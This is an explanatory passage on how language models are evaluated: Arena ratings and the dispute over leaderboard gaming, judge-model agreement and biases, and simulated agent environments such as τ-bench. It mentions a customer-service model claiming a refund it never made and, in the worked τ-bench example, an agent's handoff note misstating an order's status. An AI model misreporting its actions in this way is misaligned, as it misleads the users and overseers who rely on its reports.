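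The formula can also predict the results of battles that never took place. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, A should beat C 76% of the time. That prediction fails if preferences are circular, for example because voters prefer A to B for its jokes, B to C for its code, and C to A for its brevity.

Ratings based on few votes are uncertain, so Arena also gives each model a range of possible ranks. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose confidence intervals lie entirely above its own. In one of Arena's late-2026 tables, the top four ratings were 1526 ± 10, 1522 ± 5, 1511 ± 6 and 1507 ± 6. The fourth model's interval ends at 1513, which is below the first two intervals but inside the third, so its best possible rank is third. Its worst possible rank is tenth.

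Counting ties narrows the gaps between models' ratings, because a tie counts as evidence that two models are equal. In Arena's table, the first model leads the fourth by 19 points with ties included and by 24 with ties left out.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

Voters may like a response because it is long or neatly laid out. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, tried to remove this effect by adding style to the formula. For length alone, the adjusted version is

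log-odds that A wins = s_A − s_B + γ × (length_A − length_B) / (length_A + length_B)

and the full version has similar terms for headings, bold text and lists. The software estimates γ from the votes along with the strengths. Dividing by the total length makes 20 extra tokens matter more when the responses have 20 and 40 tokens than when they have 500 and 520. If γ were 0.5, a response twice as long as its rival would win 54% of the time against an equally strong model. That is about the advantage that the first model on the November leaderboard had over the tenth.

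Length mattered much more than the other features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models of the time, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. But Li and colleagues point out that a longer response may also be better. A worked explanation, for instance, adds both length and quality, so the adjustment could remove deserved credit.

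The formula can correct only for features that somebody thought to include, and the list has kept growing. Chen, Chiang and colleagues added emojis and emotional tone in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report*, which describes a rival voting site, adds loading time. In May 2026 Arena began to count votes from battles inserted into ordinary chats. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* records that these voters favoured the model on the left and models from the company whose model had written the earlier part of the chat. Since July 2026 the site has also ranked models with automated graders trained on its votes, according to Arena's *Product Changelog*. These graders could easily learn the voters' biases.

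### The Leaderboard Illusion

A company can also customise its model to appeal to voters, as Meta did with a version of Llama 4 that it entered in April 2025. In a statement reproduced by the blogger Willison (2025), the site's operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they promised to update their rules.

Later that month, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the problem went well beyond one model. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, whose models compete on the site. The team examined data on 2 million battles and 243 models. Their main finding was that some companies could test many versions of a model anonymously and publish only the best one's score. Meta had 27 private versions on the site in the month before it released Llama 4, and Google had 10 in the first three months of 2025.

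Picking the highest of several noisy scores gives a result that is too high on average, even if the versions of the model are equally good. To demonstrate this, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice. One copy scored 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the error margins, around 20 points each, overlapped. They did, but a company that can publish the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

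Arena had a better case on the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues estimated in a simulation that testing 10 versions would raise the best score by about 100 points, although elsewhere they give about 50 points for 20 versions. Arena objected that they had chosen the spread of the simulated scores arbitrarily, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Arena's figure is plausible if the versions are equally good. With 3,000 votes each, their ratings would have a standard error of about 6 points, and the highest-rated of 50 versions would be about 14 points too high on average.

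In practice the versions differ, so the gain can be larger. For example, two candidate versions of another Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059. Arena regards such gains as legitimate because they help companies find their best model. Singh and colleagues worry that the chosen version may be better only at pleasing Arena's voters, which can't be determined from the scores alone.

Their second complaint was that companies can collect the prompts their models answer on the site, and each additional version brings in more. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models (which anyone can download) had together received 29.7%. Arena countered that open models accounted for 40.9% of battles, not 8.8%, but the lower figure covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models to Singh and colleagues' own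 figure of 8.9% for fully open-source ones gives 38.6%, so the two sides mostly disagree about which models count as open.

It is less clear how much the data help. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on ArenaHard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, but the model gained little on other tasks. ArenaHard uses a judge model to grade answers to a fixed set of 500 prompts from the site, and Arena points out that the experiment involved no human votes. The result still suggests that a company could train for Arena's kind of prompt without improving the model much elsewhere.

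Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. The table compares them with the current rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*:

| Recommendation | Current rule |
|---|---|
| Publish every score, including those of private versions | Companies receive the scores of unreleased models privately and can withdraw a model during testing |
| Limit private versions, for example to three at once | Companies can test several versions, as far as Arena has capacity |
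| Retire closed and open models at equal rates | No such requirement |
| Choose models for battles fairly | Public models usually have equal chances, with exceptions for user experience, and the ratings correct for unequal numbers of battles |
| List all retired models | Arena keeps a public list |

The last recommendation responded to the finding that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the official list of retired models had only 47 names. Arena has also added its own rules. A company that releases a model early on the site must confirm in writing that the public version will be identical, which addresses the Llama 4 case. Since September 2025, the site has marked a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the public version.

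New votes reduce the benefit of a lucky test, but only gradually if the old ones still count. For example, a version rated 11 points too high after 3,000 private votes would still be about 5 points too high after another 3,000 votes. Access to data remains unequal because Arena still gives companies the conversations from their private tests to help them improve their models.

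## Language models as judges: agreement and bias experiments

GDPval's expert comparisons took about a year of full-time work per model, which few benchmark makers can manage. A judge model can make the same number of comparisons in hours. Researchers have spent several years measuring how far judge models' verdicts can replace human ones.

### How a judge model works

The harness sends the judge model a prompt that contains the user's request, the response and instructions on what makes a response good. The judge writes a verdict in a fixed format, often after a short explanation, and software extracts the verdict. The extraction can fail. *Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) used 14 models as judges, and 9.7% of their verdicts were missing or unusable.

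*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) described three designs, in which the judge compares two responses, scores a single response, or grades with a reference answer in the prompt. The judges in *Judge's Verdict* (2025) use the third design. They give 1 if a response fully answers the question according to the reference, 0.5 if it partly does, and 0 if it fails to answer or gets the facts wrong.

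The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Twenty models make 190 pairs per question but need only 20 single scores. Single scores can miss small differences, though, and may change with a different judge. The layout of the prompt also affects the results. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 had trouble identifying earlier responses when they split a conversation over two prompts, and did much better when one prompt showed all of it.

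Judges can also use rubrics. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests how well models design software specifications, judges decide whether a response meets each criterion on a list. A benchmark can also combine the verdicts of a panel of judges, as *Replacing Judges with Juries* (2024) proposed.

### What 85% agreement means

MT-Bench has 80 questions, each with a follow-up. In one, the model must write a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrite it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. Zheng and colleagues collected responses from six models and had GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compare them. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons, while two people agreed with each other on 81%. The common claim that judge models agree with people over 80% of the time comes from these figures.

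Both figures leave out ties, and GPT-4's verdict counted as a tie whenever it changed with the order of the responses. With ties included, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. The vote counts imply that GPT-4 and people agreed only about a third of the time when at least one of their verdicts was a tie. Agreement also rose with the gap between the models being compared, from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for very unequal ones.

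Some of this agreement is also due to chance. The kappa that Bean and colleagues used for their reviewers assumes that every option is equally likely. Cohen's kappa instead calculates chance agreement from how often each grader actually picks each option:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose a judge and a person both prefer the newer of two models 82.5% of the time. Even if neither read the responses, they would agree on 0.825² + 0.175², or about 71% of comparisons. If they actually agree on 85%, then

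κ = (0.85 − 0.71) / (1 − 0.71) ≈ 0.48

so they have achieved a little under half of the agreement that chance left available.

*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) reports almost exactly these two numbers for good judges on MT-Bench, but the gap between them has a different cause. The paper puts chance agreement at about one third, which would turn 85% agreement into a kappa of 0.78. The rest of the gap arises because the kappa counts ties and the 85% leaves them out. Zheng and colleagues' figure of 66% agreement with ties is consistent with this explanation, since it gives a kappa of 0.49.

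By the same calculation, two people on MT-Bench reach a kappa of only about 0.45. A judge at 0.48 therefore agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other, and the low number mostly reflects questions on which reasonable people differ. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) recommends grouping items by how much the human raters agree, then comparing the judge with a held-out person within each group. Otherwise, the mix of easy and contested items in the test could make a judge look better or worse than it is.

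### Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks

Norman and colleagues tested 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026 and collected about 541,000 judgments. Besides MT-Bench they used JudgeBench, where one of the two responses is objectively correct, and RewardBench, where people have marked one response as preferred. They also repeated many of the comparisons, both unchanged and with the responses swapped. These are the results for seven of the judges:

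| Judge | κ on MT-Bench | κ on JudgeBench | κ on RewardBench | Repeatability (MT-Bench) | Verdict changes after swap: MT-Bench, JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 3.5%, 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.96 | 3.8%, 2.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.77 | 0.95 | 7.7%, 25.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.93 | 11.4%, 10.5% |
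| Minimax M2.7 | 0.43 | 0.72 | 0.83 | 0.89 | 18.1%, 15.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 18.9%, 36.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 12.7%, 38.0% |

Judges have become much better at spotting the correct response. In *JudgeBench* (2024), a judge based on GPT-4o chose correctly about 57% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In 2026, Norman and colleagues reported 96% for the best two judges. They leave out ties, which raises scores, but GPT-4o still gets only 67% by their method. This progress hardly shows on MT-Bench. Kappa on JudgeBench rose from 0.31 for GPT-4o to 0.49 for GPT-4.1 and 0.61 for GPT-5.4, while on MT-Bench all three scored between 0.45 and 0.46.

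The ranking of judges depends on the benchmark. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a fall of 15 places (the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14). Its 5th place is weak evidence that it judges better than the models ranked just below it, because the judges ranked 5th to 17th on MT-Bench are all within 3.5 points of one another and each kappa, based on 2,391 items, has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Norman and colleagues write that two judges were in the top three on every benchmark, but in their table only Gemini 3.1 Pro is, because Claude Opus 4.6 came 4th on RewardBench.

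The judges ran with their reasoning switched off or restricted where possible, to keep them comparable. Judges that reason at length before deciding might do better.

### The grading scale

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six judge models score 150 items on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. They measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which reaches 1 only if the scores are identical, so a judge that ranks responses correctly but scores them all too high lowers the correlation. Agreement between the average person and the average judge was 0.853 on the 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

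This is weak evidence for always scoring out of five, since the 0–100 scale did almost as well and the 0–10 scale did best on the MT-Bench items. The type of task mattered much more. On the 0–5 scale, the panel of model judges had a reliability of 0.97 when rating how similar two sentences are, but only 0.63 on MT-Bench and 0.57 on summaries. The panel of people scored 0.90 on MT-Bench and 0.93 on summaries. Averaging 12 people smooths out more disagreement than averaging six models, but the gap remains when the MT-Bench figures are converted to single raters, at about 0.43 for a person and 0.22 for a model.

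### Position

If a judge's verdict changes when the order of two responses is swapped, the change can't be due to their quality. Zheng and colleagues made this test hard by having GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, so that the two responses were very similar. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders 65% of the time. Claude v1 did so 24% of the time, and 75% of the time it picked whichever response came first.

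Some verdicts would change even without a swap, because models often sample their answers at random. In *Justice or Prejudice?*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) controlled for this with CALM, a system that tests for 12 biases. CALM changes one feature of a response or prompt at a time, records how often the verdict stays the same, and compares that with how often it stays the same when the question is repeated unchanged. Claude 3.5 kept its verdict 83% of the time after a swap and 92% after a repeat, so about half of its changes could have been random. For ChatGPT, the figures were 57% and 91%. With three or four responses to choose from, most of the judges kept their verdict less than half the time.

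A highly repeatable judge can still have position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge that Norman and colleagues tested, but when it judged pairs in both orders, it favored one position 69% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from an unbiased judge. They also found that the usual software for running RewardBench with judge models always shows the better response first, so a judge that always picked the first response would score 100%. They had to shuffle the order to make kappa meaningful.

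Shuffling the order of the answers keeps either model from benefiting overall, but position still affects individual verdicts. If a judge chooses by position alone on a fifth of pairs, those verdicts become random, and a model that should win 80% of the time wins 74%. A more careful method is to ask in both orders and count contradictory verdicts as ties, which doubles the number of judgments.

### Length and tone

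To test for length bias, Zheng and colleagues took 23 responses that contained numbered lists. They had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information and put the reworded version in front of the original, so that a five-item list became a ten-item list. As judges, GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the padded response in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two.

Newer judges are much less biased by length. In CALM, judges kept their verdict 88% to 98% of the time after one response was lengthened. All 21 judges in Norman and colleagues' test scored 0.010 or lower on a measure of length bias where 0 is ideal, although the test used only one grading prompt. Judges may now be more reliable than Arena's voters when responses differ in length.

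Tone had a larger effect in CALM. Verdicts on factual answers almost never changed when the judges saw the same answers again, but rewriting an answer in an emotional tone changed 20% to 35% of them. Whether this is a bias is debatable. In one example, the rewritten answer adds a lament about the cruelty of reality to a comparison of two decimals, and a person could fairly prefer the plain version. The effect of telling a judge that 90% of people preferred one response is more clearly a bias. Verdicts then stayed the same only 61% to 79% of the time, compared with 86% to 93% when the judgment was repeated with nothing changed.

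### The judge's own output

Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 gave its own responses a win rate 10% higher than people did, and Claude v1 gave its own a win rate 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 didn't favour its own responses, and some judges also favoured other models, so the researchers left open whether models are biased towards their own responses.

Self-preference is hard to measure because a strong model's responses may deserve high scores. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), GPT-5.5 scored its own responses 0.86 points higher than other models' responses, and Grok 4.3 scored its own 0.67 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the experimenters controlled for confounding factors.

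Researchers have tried several ways to separate a judge's bias towards its own responses from the quality of those responses. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compares the score a judge gives its own response with a trusted judgment of the same response. CALM uses other judges' scores for the comparison. GPT-4-Turbo scored its own responses 9% higher than the other judges did, and ChatGPT scored its own 17% lower, but this comparison can't distinguish a judge that gives every response a high score from one that favours only its own. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer to a hard question because it fails to detect the error. The paper proposes comparing how often a judge chooses its own wrong answers with how often it chooses equally bad answers from a model of similar ability.

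*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical questions, found that every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges ranked the same answer, even after adjustments for position and each judge's general generosity. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of the effect. One likely explanation is that whatever led a judge to give an answer also leads it to rank that answer highly. If so, hiding names can't help much, and neither can a clearer rubric if the judge misreads the facts in the same way when it answers and when it judges.

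The two 2026 experiments with opposite results used different tasks and controls, so the size of the bias probably varies. The safest precaution is to use a judge that isn't among the models being compared. This may not be enough, because earlier work summarised in *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that judges also favour models from their own family and models that behave like them.

### Leniency

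Jain and colleagues studied judges that approve too much. They had 14 models write feedback on 366 faulty Python programs written by high-school students, then had the same models judge whether each piece of feedback was valid. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the models. Most judges recognised over 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

Overall accuracy hides this problem because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge with those two rates is right about 91% of the time, while one that approved everything would be right 92.5%. AICET's *LLM-As-a-Judge Evaluations*, the team's summary, calls this rubber-stamping.

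The consequences are more serious when models fail more often. If a judge passes a share q₁ of good responses and catches a share q₀ of bad ones, then a model with a true pass rate θ gets a reported rate of

reported = θ × q₁ + (1 − θ) × (1 − q₀)

With q₁ = 0.96 and q₀ = 0.25, two very different models look similar:

| True pass rate | Good responses passed | Bad responses passed | Reported pass rate |
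|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 48% | 37.5% | about 86% |
| 80% | 76.8% | 15% | about 92% |

The gap between the two models has shrunk from 30 points to about 6. Both look better than they are, and detecting the difference between them now takes about 11 times as many items.

Adding more judges helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught just 19% of invalid feedback. Letting any four judges veto a response raised this to 31%, but no panel of these judges could have caught everything, because more than a quarter of the invalid feedback got past all 14.

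Some judges are less lenient. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught 53.5% of the invalid feedback but recognised only 83.8% of the valid feedback. The largest error that any single judge made about a model was an underestimate. It estimated that 75.2% of Qwen Coder Plus's feedback was valid, while people had found 92.8% valid. In *M-GATE* (2026), a translation benchmark, judges scored responses slightly lower than people did. The Singapore study used only one task and models from 2025 or earlier, so its rates may not hold for a current judge on another task.

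Giving a judge a reference answer can make it accept far fewer wrong solutions. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-4 as a judge on mathematics questions and found that it accepted wrong solutions in 14 of 20 cases, including some for problems it could solve when asked separately. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate prompt, then showing it that solution as a reference, reduced them to 3. Apparently the wrong solution in the prompt had been misleading it.

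### Correcting the score with human labels

If people label a sample of the responses, an evaluator can estimate q₁ and q₀ and work backwards. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, adapt a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

θ = (reported + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For the weaker model above, this gives (0.855 + 0.25 − 1) / 0.21, which is the correct 50%. The raw score can be too high or too low. With a judge that passes 90% of good responses and rejects 70% of bad ones, it is too high when the true pass rate is below 75% and too low when the true rate is above that. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples with this judge, a 95% interval less than 10 points wide requires about 200 human labels, even with unlimited judge verdicts.

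The divisor, q₀ + q₁ − 1, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. Dividing by a small number magnifies every error in the estimated rates. Suppose people label 100 good and 100 bad responses, and the judge's verdicts on the rest are free. For a true pass rate of 50%, the margins of error are roughly:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Corrected score, judge with 96% and 25% | ±22 points |
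| Corrected score, judge with 90% and 90% | ±5 points |
| Human labels alone, on 200 random responses | ±7 points |

With the lenient judge, an evaluator would do better to ignore the judge and report the human labels.

The formula also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on every model. Suppose two models both have a true pass rate of 70%, but the judge catches 25% of the first model's bad responses and 45% of the second's. The reported rates are about 90% and 84%. If the evaluator estimates the judge's error rates on the first model and applies them to both, the corrected rates are 70% and 41%, which widens the false gap from 6 points to 29.

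Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such differences in real data. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the divisor for one judge was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. In one comparison, using the same error rates for both models gave a confidently negative difference when the true difference was positive. The problem was smaller on mathematics questions, where the same judge's divisors were 0.52 and 0.40.

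Fiedler got steadier results from a method called PPI++, which starts with the human labels for each model and uses the judge only to refine them:

θ = human pass rate on the sample + λ × (judge's pass rate on all items − judge's pass rate on the sample)

Choosing the weight λ to minimise the variance gives a useless judge a weight near zero. Lee and colleagues object that this method becomes biased if the labelled sample differs from the test, for example by containing easier questions. The simplest way to use the method without this bias is to label a random sample of each model's own responses to the test, though this means paying for new labels for every model.

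Jain and colleagues tried to avoid that expense by estimating all the judges' error rates together from models whose outputs people had already labelled. With five labelled models, their predictions for the sixth were off by about 1.2 points. However, the six models were fairly similar, so guessing the average of the other five would have been off by only 2.3 points. With no labelled models, the error was 15.8 points.

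An evaluator who wants only a ranking may not need a correction. If the judge's error rates are the same for every model and the correction's divisor is positive, a better model gets a higher expected score. Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Judging LLMs* that rankings based only on judge models were robust on many datasets but not all.

### Cost and the choice of grader

Judge models cost far less than people. *JudgmentBench* contains 3,069 judgments by practising lawyers of model-written answers to 30 legal tasks. Snorkel AI, in its account of the same project (also titled *JudgmentBench*), values the lawyers' time at roughly $242,000, or about $79 per judgment. At the list prices Norman and colleagues give, Claude Opus 4.6 could make all the judgments for about $380 and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B for about $11, if each judgment required reading 20,000 tokens and writing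 1,000. GPT-oss 120B is a worse judge (its kappa on JudgeBench was 0.69, against 0.88 for Claude Opus 4.6), but using either would leave plenty of money for human labels on a sample. Less specialised human work also costs less. The Singapore team's experts spent about 200 hours on some 5,000 pieces of feedback, or under two and a half minutes each.

Judges can also apply the same standard to every response, whereas the standards of Arena's voters rose over time. But hosted models can change without notice, so evaluators can only rely on this advantage if they keep a fixed copy of the judge. Agreement with experts doesn't guarantee that a judge is stable either. To test whether the two go together, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026), in *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, gave the same Thai bar-exam essays to 26 judges and three trained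 examiners.

Judges agree most closely with people when they score against explicit criteria. In *SLR-Eval*, a single judge agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria and two reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%, with kappas of 0.74 and 0.75. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the judges' agreement by only about one point. Averaging scores removes noise, which can make judges appear to match people when they don't. In *M-GATE*, the average of three judges correlated with the average of three people at 0.78, above the 0.71 between two individual people but below the roughly 0.88 expected between the averages of two three-person panels.

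Graders can agree closely on rubric scores even when the rubric is a poor measure of quality. Two graders can agree, for example, that a badly argued memo mentions every required point. In *JudgmentBench*, lawyers evaluated responses designed to be at three levels of quality. Their pairwise choices recovered the intended order substantially better than their rubric scores did.

A model judge's explanations can be useful to human graders. When graders disagreed with GPT-4's verdict, Zheng and colleagues showed them its reasons. The graders then called the verdict reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own in 34%. Some had presumably overlooked something, though a fluent explanation can also persuade people to accept a wrong verdict.

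For answers with one correct value, a matching rule is usually the best choice, because it costs almost nothing to run and anyone can inspect its errors. A test program is the natural choice for code whose behaviour can be checked. If correct answers vary too much in form for a rule to match, a language model judge can score them against a reference answer, and an evaluator can check the judge's scores on a small sample.

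Language model judges with explicit criteria suit long responses when the important qualities can be listed and there are too many responses for people to read. Without such criteria, having the judge compare each pair of responses in both orders is good enough to detect large differences, such as whether a new version of a model is clearly worse than the last. The judge should come from a different family than the models it compares, and the evaluator should measure separately how many good responses the judge accepts and how many bad ones it rejects.

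Human judges are still preferable when two models perform similarly, when quality is partly a matter of taste, or when the model judge couldn't have answered correctly itself. They are also worth their cost when failures are rare but serious, as in medical advice. Because failures are rare there, a model judge could miss three quarters of the bad responses and still be 99% accurate.

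## Simulated environments: how they are built and scored

To test models that take actions, benchmark makers build simulated environments, such as a mock shop with customers and orders, and check what the model did there. They do this because a customer-service model can tell a customer that it has issued a refund when it hasn't. A judge model that reads only the conversation may well pass that answer, but a program that checks the shop's database would catch it.

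The model also needs an environment to act in. The questions in GSM8K stay the same whatever the model answers, so Cobbe and colleagues could prepare them all in advance. But an agent's actions affect what it sees next. If it searches for flights on the wrong date, for example, it should see the flights for that date. Nobody can write every possible reply in advance, so a program has to work out the result of each action.

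Real websites make poor tests. *WebArena* (2023), which introduced a set of imitation websites, points out that live sites block bots with CAPTCHAs and change their content and settings, so two models tested a month apart wouldn't face the same tasks. *WebAnything* (2026), which describes a way to automatically turn real websites into practice ones, adds that a live site is hard to put into a chosen starting state and hard to isolate safely. An agent practising shopping on a real site, for example, could make real purchases.

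### The parts of an environment

Most environments have the following parts, though some have no other parties:

- The starting state is everything that exists before the model acts, such as the files on a computer or the orders in a database.
- The tools are the actions open to the model, such as clicking, typing a command or cancelling an order.
- The rules limit what the model may do with its tools. Software enforces some of them, while others are only text that the model should follow.
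- The other parties are the people the model deals with. Usually another language model plays them, as a simulated user.
- The stopping condition ends the attempt, for example when the customer is satisfied or the model reaches a limit. An agent in τ-bench gets 30 actions, and one in Terminal-Bench 4.0 gets eight hours.
- The grader decides whether the attempt passes.

Many graders only compare the final state with the state the task should have produced. The tests in Terminal-Bench 2.0 work this way, and Snorkel AI notes that they ignore the agent's commands and intermediate steps. This is fair to an agent that solves the task in an unusual way, but it misses any rule violation that doesn't affect the final state. A grader that checks the steps can catch such violations, but it may also fail a good solution because the agent didn't call the expected tool. When the task is to find information,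 such as a price, the grader has to check the written answer because looking something up doesn't change the database. Checking written answers brings back the matching problems that caused Peter's "$7.00" to be marked wrong.

Some benchmarks combine these checks. AutomationBench-AA tests agents on office workflows across simulated business applications. Artificial Analysis scores each task by the share of objectives the agent completed, but gives zero if the agent violated any guardrail. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% in September 2026, although it completed every objective without a violation in only 41.6% of the workflows.

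### One customer-service task from start to finish

The retail part of τ-bench simulates a small online shop. Its database holds 500 customers, 50 types of product and 1,000 orders, and the agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. Under the policy document, the agent must first identify the customer by email address or by name and postcode. It must also describe any change and get an explicit yes before making it. The exchange tool works only once per order, so the agent has to collect all the items into one list before using it.

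In Yao and colleagues' task 0, GPT-4 plays a customer called Yusuf Rossi. According to its instructions, which the agent never sees, Rossi wants to exchange two of the five items in a recent order: the keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and the thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with a coloured backlight, Rossi will take one with no backlight. Rossi also wants to settle everything in one go.

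The agent, GPT-4o, starts well. Rossi mentions "a couple of exchanges", declines to share an email address and gives a name and postcode instead, which the policy allows. Rossi describes the keyboard. The database lists the ideal model as unavailable, so the agent offers two alternatives, and Rossi picks the one with no backlight, as instructed. The agent describes the exchange, gets Rossi's confirmation and calls the exchange tool for the keyboard alone.

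That call is the mistake, because it changes the order's status from "delivered" to "exchange requested". When Rossi brings up the thermostat, the agent finds the right replacement and gets another confirmation, but the tool returns an error because it accepts only delivered orders. The agent then transfers Rossi to a human, with a note that wrongly lists the order as still "delivered".

The grader compares the final database with the one that the reference solution, a single exchange of both items, would have produced:

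| Part of the order | At the start | Expected at the end | Actual at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status | Delivered | Exchange requested | Exchange requested |
| Items to exchange | None | Keyboard and thermostat | Keyboard |
| Refund due | None | $16.63 | $3.17 |

The two final databases differ, so the agent gets 0. The full rule is

reward = r(database) × r(answer)

where both terms are 0 or 1, so an agent must get both right to pass. Rossi's task requires no particular information in the answer. In another task, a customer called Mei Davis wants to know how much money two different options would save, and the agent's messages must contain both "54.04" and "41.64".

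The simulated user arguably shares the blame for the failed exchange, since it approved the keyboard exchange without mentioning the thermostat. Yao and colleagues reply that real customers don't know a shop's rules either. The verdict seems fair, because Rossi had announced more than one exchange and the policy requires the agent to ask whether the list is complete.

This kind of grading works only if each task has exactly one correct final database. If Rossi's instructions didn't say which keyboard to accept, the simulated user might choose differently on each run. Yao and colleagues therefore ran a GPT-4 agent on each task, read what happened and rewrote the instructions until they saw no ambiguity. In a later run, four of the 40 failures they examined still came from typos or unclear instructions, which they then fixed.

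An agent can produce a matching database without following the policy, for example by making the right exchange without asking for confirmation. Removing the policy lowered GPT-4o's success rate on the retail tasks only from 61.2% to 56.8%, presumably because the shop's rules are close to common sense. On the airline tasks, where the rules on baggage and refunds are more arbitrary, the rate fell from 33.2% to 10.8%. The airline score is therefore much better evidence that a model can follow unfamiliar written rules.

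### What the successors changed

Rossi could only talk, but a customer whose phone has stopped working also has to operate it. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a telecom company whose simulated customers have 30 tools of their own for checking and changing the settings of a mock phone. If the agent asks whether airplane mode is on, the simulated user can check the phone. This also makes the simulated user more dependable, because the phone's state determines what it can report. The simulated user made errors in 16% of telecom conversations and 40% of retail ones. It made critical errors in 6% of telecom conversations and 12% of retail ones.

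A program generates the telecom tasks by combining possible faults. Each fault has code that causes it, code that fixes it and code that checks whether the phone works again. The combinations yield 2,285 tasks, of which the team selected 114. The software confirms that each task remains unsolved until every fix has run, so an agent that does nothing can't pass.

The design also helps show where an agent is weak. The agent's success rate was about 20 percentage points higher when it controlled the phone itself than when it had to guide a customer through the same repairs. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in communication and coordination.

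τ³-bench, from March 2026, made information harder to find. Shi, Zytek and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Knowledge*, describe a bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents. The agent has to search these for the relevant policies and even for the names of many of its tools. A customer who has lost a wallet may ask to freeze a card, for instance, when the bank's rules require the agent to cancel it. The best model completed 25.5% of the 97 tasks at release. When the team put the necessary documents directly in the prompt, the best score was still only 39.7%, so search was only part of the problem.

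The bank's simulated customers are also more tightly scripted than Rossi. If the agent freezes all three of one customer's cards, the script tells the customer to reveal that one of them has turned up in a jacket pocket. A language model writes the rest of the conversation freely. Grading still depends on the database, and according to *Learning on the Job* (2026), it is fully deterministic for all but one task.

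*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) moved the customer-service tasks to live phone calls, in which the simulated customer can interrupt. Sierra, the company behind the series, reports in its announcement of τ³-bench that voice agents completed 31% to 51% of tasks with clean audio and 26% to 38% with realistic noise and interruptions. Text agents that reason before replying reached about 85%. Voice agents often failed because they misheard a name or email address and could not identify the customer. τ³-bench also corrected wrong reference actions and ambiguous instructions in the older tasks. Outside teams had found many of these problems.

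### Websites, desktops and terminals

The shop and the bank exist only as databases. WebArena, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench give the agent software that people actually use:

| | WebArena | OSWorld | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World | Copies of a shop, a forum and other sites | A desktop computer with ordinary applications | A computer that the agent controls by typing commands |
| Tasks | 812 | 369 | 66 |
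| Grader | Text matching, a judge model or a check of the site's state | A script for each task that checks the computer's state | Test programs that check the files the agent leaves |
| Recent figure | About 78% (people) | 85.4% (Claude Mythos Preview) | 59.1% (GPT-6 Astra) |

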